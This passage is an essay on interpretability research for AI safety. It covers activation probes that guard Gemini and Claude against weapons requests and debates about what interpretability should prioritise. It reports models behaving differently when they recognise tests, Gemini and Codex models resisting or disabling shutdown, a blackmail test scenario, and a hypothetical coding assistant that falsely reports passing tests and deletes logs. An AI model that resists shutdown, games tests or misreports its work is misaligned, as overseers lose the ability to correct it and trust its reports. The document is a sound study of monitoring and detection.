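Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the thresholds. The chosen probe had a slightly higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.64% against 2.04%) but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for the clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

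An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well as the chosen probe, but training it cost 22 times as much. An automated search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs, found designs that performed about as well as the researchers' own. Like the chosen probe, these were trained only on short prompts.

The table shows the main weaknesses. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns and flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. These probes also examine only what the user writes, not the model's response.

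### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses probes as part of its defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the company tested ways to reuse a model's activations and found that a classifier adding only one layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that followed, in which a linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude as it produces each token. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model.

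The probe has to judge a response before it is finished, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the tokens unequally. They first average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens to get z_t, and then compute

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all tokens s in the exchange

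loss = Σ weight of token t × logistic loss at token t

If one token scores −3 and another 3, the first gets about 0.2% of the weight and the second about 99.8%. The probe can then rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any token that looks harmful.

When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with the separate classifier's:

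final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier were more likely to make different errors.

The probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% more computation, down from 23.7% for the first version.

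The researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the system's decisions normally don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of a million requests. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

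The 0.05% refusal rate is much lower than the original classifiers' 0.38%. An Anthropic system without probes refused even less production traffic, 0.038%, but used about 40 times as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. People can still deliberately evade both companies' systems, although Anthropic's testers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

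## What researchers argue interpretability should prioritise

The probes that guard Gemini and Claude work even though nobody fully understands how those models process a dangerous request. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability research should now aim to build more tools of this kind or to explain what models compute. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were applying simple tools such as probing and steering to safety problems.

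### Concrete problems and simple methods

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda had said in an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

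The team now picks a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on an existing model. Its main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the usual alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to test awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

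Claude would not necessarily misbehave 8% of the time outside tests. The direction might also encode something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it happened.

Some researchers recommend starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations. The same explanation may not hold for other models, since some of OpenAI's Codex models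 occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The case for proxy tasks rests largely on the team's experience with SAEs. Through much of 2024, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned much more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful requests. For exploratory projects, the team now aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and advises against extending the deadline more than once.

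A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this "might be true" and want some of the field to keep following its curiosity, but they think too many interpretability researchers already do. Neither side has good evidence about what share of researchers should work this way. Newton and Darwin are examples chosen because they succeeded, and the team admits that it finds overcrowding hard to judge.

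### A reliable diagnosis of the whole model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a much more ambitious goal, an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

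Amodei's main reason is that a model's behaviour is poor evidence when researchers suspect deception. He writes that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Judging by his own figures, the goal was far away. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had identified roughly 3% of them at most. It had also traced only a small number of the millions of circuits it expects to exist. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it hopes to sell explanations of AI decisions. So does Goodfire, an interpretability company whose *On Optimism for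 Interpretability* is similarly confident.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding a few days after the DeepMind post. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows much more at once, including mistakes in assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning.

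Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in all. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, so part of the improvement comes from the models. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding.

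One commenter replied that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for partial answers with better support, his position would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. This is a strong objection to the goal of full understanding, but a weaker one to Amodei's scan, which would only need a high probability of catching serious problems.

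In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare six research programmes and conclude that none is best for every purpose. One of the six studies training in order to predict and prevent bad behaviour before it develops. They recommend ambitious research to anyone who wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour in the long term, but note that nobody can offer that guarantee yet because the results of such research still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

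### Doubts about understanding models from their parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that networks are complex systems, which scientists rarely explain from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could have built something far smaller. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

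The argument about size is convincing for explanations of an entire model but less so for single behaviours, because a paragraph may be enough to explain why Gemini disabled a shutdown script. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes the related point that engineers do verify important individual programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, even though it is impossible to prove certain things about programs in general.

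Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. The components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. After reviewing this and four other disappointments, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent".

Christopher Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find a record-breaking image classifier. Later, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for another type of language model. These cases refute that claim, but they are improvements in performance and don't show that interpretability has made AI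 much safer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead propose representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. But their objection about unusual cases also applies to this method, because a pattern that researchers find by comparing typical examples may not cover rare ones.

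### Understanding for its own sake

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as research that produces causal, falsifiable explanations, so a monitor that works for unknown reasons would fall outside the field.

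*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that practical tests will crowd out explanations of how models work. Research on a model's activations takes more effort than prompting, but a pragmatic team judges both by task score. It will therefore drop projects that teach it something about the model but score lower than a good prompt. Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to describe activations in words. These descriptions may include information that isn't in the activations, and nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it. Yogesh concludes that the method may fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

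The conclusion about safety goes too far, since a monitor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The worry about crowding out research is more serious. Nanda and colleagues partly answer it by counting predictions as proxy tasks. For example, a researcher who thinks they understand a behaviour can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, then test the prediction.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on test awareness, prefers to explore first and use such tasks mainly to check the results. His team found many directions that stopped Claude from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it more willing to blackmail someone in a test scenario. A team that aimed only to stop those remarks could have stopped after finding one of these directions and concluded that Claude was safe.

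### Matching each claim to its evidence

Joshi and colleagues are less concerned with which projects researchers choose than with what they conclude. They sort claims into three levels, using refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- Association: a probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows only that refusal is decodable there.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The researcher can say so for the conditions tested, but can't call this *the* refusal mechanism.
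- Counterfactual: the model complied with one particular harmful request, and the researcher claims that a certain change would have made it refuse. This requires stating exactly what else stays the same.

They apply the same reasoning to proxy tasks. A method might succeed on the proxy for a reason unrelated to the real goal, so researchers should expect that success to carry over only if they have ruled out such reasons. This is the strongest reply to the pragmatic position, and Nanda and colleagues accept much of it. They warn that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now".

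Joshi and colleagues' own example is less persuasive. They explain the poor performance of SAE probes on unfamiliar data by saying that the training data did not determine which features would generalise. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes trained on the same data did better, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest more than the method supported. Under a more lenient reading of common phrases, the figure was 47.0%. These figures are rough because Claude Opus 4.5 made the main judgements, with human oversight, and the seven language models that repeated the exercise flagged between 34% and 66% of the claims. The study also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, whereas its accompanying checklist treats it as a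 claim of association.

In the most common mismatch, which did not involve probes, researchers changed some activations, saw an effect and then wrote as if they had found the one circuit responsible. If that pattern is real, the move from probing to interventions did not stop researchers from overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues cite Kramár and colleagues' paper on the Gemini probes as one example of careful wording. It reports how well the probes perform and makes no claim about how the model works.

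### What researchers mean by taste

Several of these arguments depend on research taste, but researchers mean different things by it. Nanda and colleagues mean the ability to judge which findings deserve more work. They think exploratory research requires more of it than research with a fixed task, and they credit Lindsey's team with it. Hendrycks and Hiscott mean an aesthetic preference. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes", who want a complete and orderly explanation despite the field's poor record. Nanda and colleagues admit to a similar bias towards "fancy" methods. Gao does not appeal to taste, but wants researchers to value rigour more highly, because stricter tests tend to make papers look less impressive.

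None of them presents evidence that good taste predicts useful work. As Nanda and colleagues point out, Lindsey's team is a poor test because it can study new Claude models before almost anyone else, which makes interesting discoveries easier. Nanda and colleagues' own record is a reason for caution about expert judgement. They were wrong about how well SAE probes would work on unfamiliar data, and they say they would have expected SAEs to help with steering against test awareness, where a simple direction worked at least as well.

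Hendrycks may have judged interpretability's prospects better. In what is evidently his comment on the DeepMind post, he says he left interpretability out of an earlier list of safety problems because he doubted it, and he calls the team's change of direction "entirely foreseeable". But one forecast is little evidence that he can judge research directions in general, and the team still considers work on activations valuable. A proper test would be to ask researchers to predict which of many proposed projects will succeed, then compare their accuracy with that of people outside the field.

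A preference for neat explanations might be why people enter the field, but it is also weak evidence that those explanations are correct. Researchers can find out whether their results hold up only by running experiments.

### How the positions use the history of probing

Joshi and colleagues appeal to the history of probing most directly. They cite four critiques to argue that a model may not use a property that a probe can decode. Amnesic probing and Ravichander and colleagues' experiments support this, but Hewitt and Liang's control tasks support a different point, that a probe may have memorised its labels.

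Amodei's history of the field goes from image models to Anthropic's work on language models in 2021 and leaves out probing. The omission matters because researchers who scan a model for deceptive features have to ask, as linguists did with probes, whether the model uses what they detect. He does point out that researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and observe the effect.

Hendrycks and Hiscott leave probing out of their list of disappointments, although its early popularity and later criticism would have suited their argument. Including it would also have raised doubts about their alternative, because looking for a direction that represents honesty is close to training a linear probe. In the AxBench comparison, linear probes detected concepts well but steered models poorly.

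Nanda and colleagues draw their lessons from SAEs and recommend probes as one of the first methods to try. The history of probing supports their emphasis on usefulness. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, researchers complained more often that interpretability was not useful than that its methods were unreliable. But many probes did well on their own test data and failed on anything else, which is a reason to distrust any single proxy task.

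### Three months to find out whether a model knows its answer is false

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed, although the log in its prompt shows three failures. A team has three months to find out whether the model knows its report is false. None of these researchers discusses this exact case, but their general advice suggests quite different plans.

The team first has to decide what "knows" means. A probe could almost certainly decode the failures from the activations, because the log is in the prompt and the probe could just detect a copy of the word "failed". Stricter definitions would require that the model describe the log correctly if asked in another way, or that information about the failures affect what it does.

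A pragmatic team would spend the first few days reading the model's written reasoning and asking it, in a new conversation, what the log shows. If it misreads the log again, the original error was probably an honest mistake. The confident tone of the original report would not help settle this, since Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can assign high certainty to a wrong answer even when they have the information to give the right one.

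If the model reads the log correctly, the team would try different instructions and then a probe. Engels thinks a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe, except when cost matters or when researchers may not be able to trust what a model writes, as with deception. The team would train the probe on honest and false reports that follow the same prompt, so that it can't tell them apart by recognising the instructions. The team would stop if, after two weeks or one extension, nothing predicted new false reports better than asking the model.

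This plan could stop the false reports without showing why the model made them. Suppose they disappear when the prompt says "always list failed tests". The model may have misunderstood what to report, or it may have knowingly hidden the failures until told not to. Nanda and colleagues also think it would be reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until there are better natural examples of lying, so some pragmatic teams might not take on the project.

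Amodei's approach would give little weight to the model's own account. The team would look for features that become active when the model reads the failures, and trace their influence on the report. Gao's approach would more likely begin with a small, easily interpreted model trained on a simpler version of the task. Either team should abandon its proposed circuit if disabling the rest of the network changes the false reports. Gao's team should also stop if it finds no similar circuit in the real assistant. The main risk is the three-month deadline. The Chinchilla study took months to partly explain one task, so the team might understand a small model by then and still know little about the assistant.

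A team following Hendrycks and Hiscott would compare overall patterns of activity in honest and false reports, find a direction that separates them, and strengthen the honest side. It would stop if this did not make reports more accurate. The test would need to include logs without failures, because otherwise a direction that only makes the model write "failed" more often could appear to make it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar problem with a direction that favoured the answer "True" whether or not it was correct. Even a successful direction might miss unusual kinds of false report, and it would not explain how the model produces false reports.

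Joshi and colleagues' checklist would have the team first write down the claim it wants to make and the evidence that claim needs. To show that the failures affect the model's behaviour, the team could replace the activations for the log with activations from a run in which every test passed. But if the model always reports success, its report won't change, whether or not its activations represented the failures. The team therefore has to find another behaviour that depends on the failures.

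Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant deletes the log after 60 of 100 false reports. When the team copies in activations from the successful run, the assistant deletes the log after 10 of 100. The drop is good evidence that information about the failures influences the deletions. It doesn't prove that the model knew in any particular case, which would be a counterfactual claim. If the team can't find a behaviour of this kind, it should claim only that the failures are decodable. The plan's weakness is that it may produce a careful conclusion about one narrow situation but no usable detector.

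A team that followed its curiosity would not start with a fixed experiment. Lindsey's colleagues explored how Claude represents its role as an assistant for a month or two before they found something they could test. Similar exploration might show that the question is badly posed, for instance because the assistant writes its report out of habit and hardly uses the log. The team should drop any explanation that doesn't lead to correct predictions, but it could still easily spend most of the three months on something interesting that is unrelated to false reports.

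Most of these plans can be combined. Asking the model and changing its instructions take a few days and may reveal a simple mistake. If they don't, the team could spend the rest of the first month on a probe and the next two months finding and testing a behaviour that depends on the failures. Only a full account of the circuit is unlikely to fit into three months.
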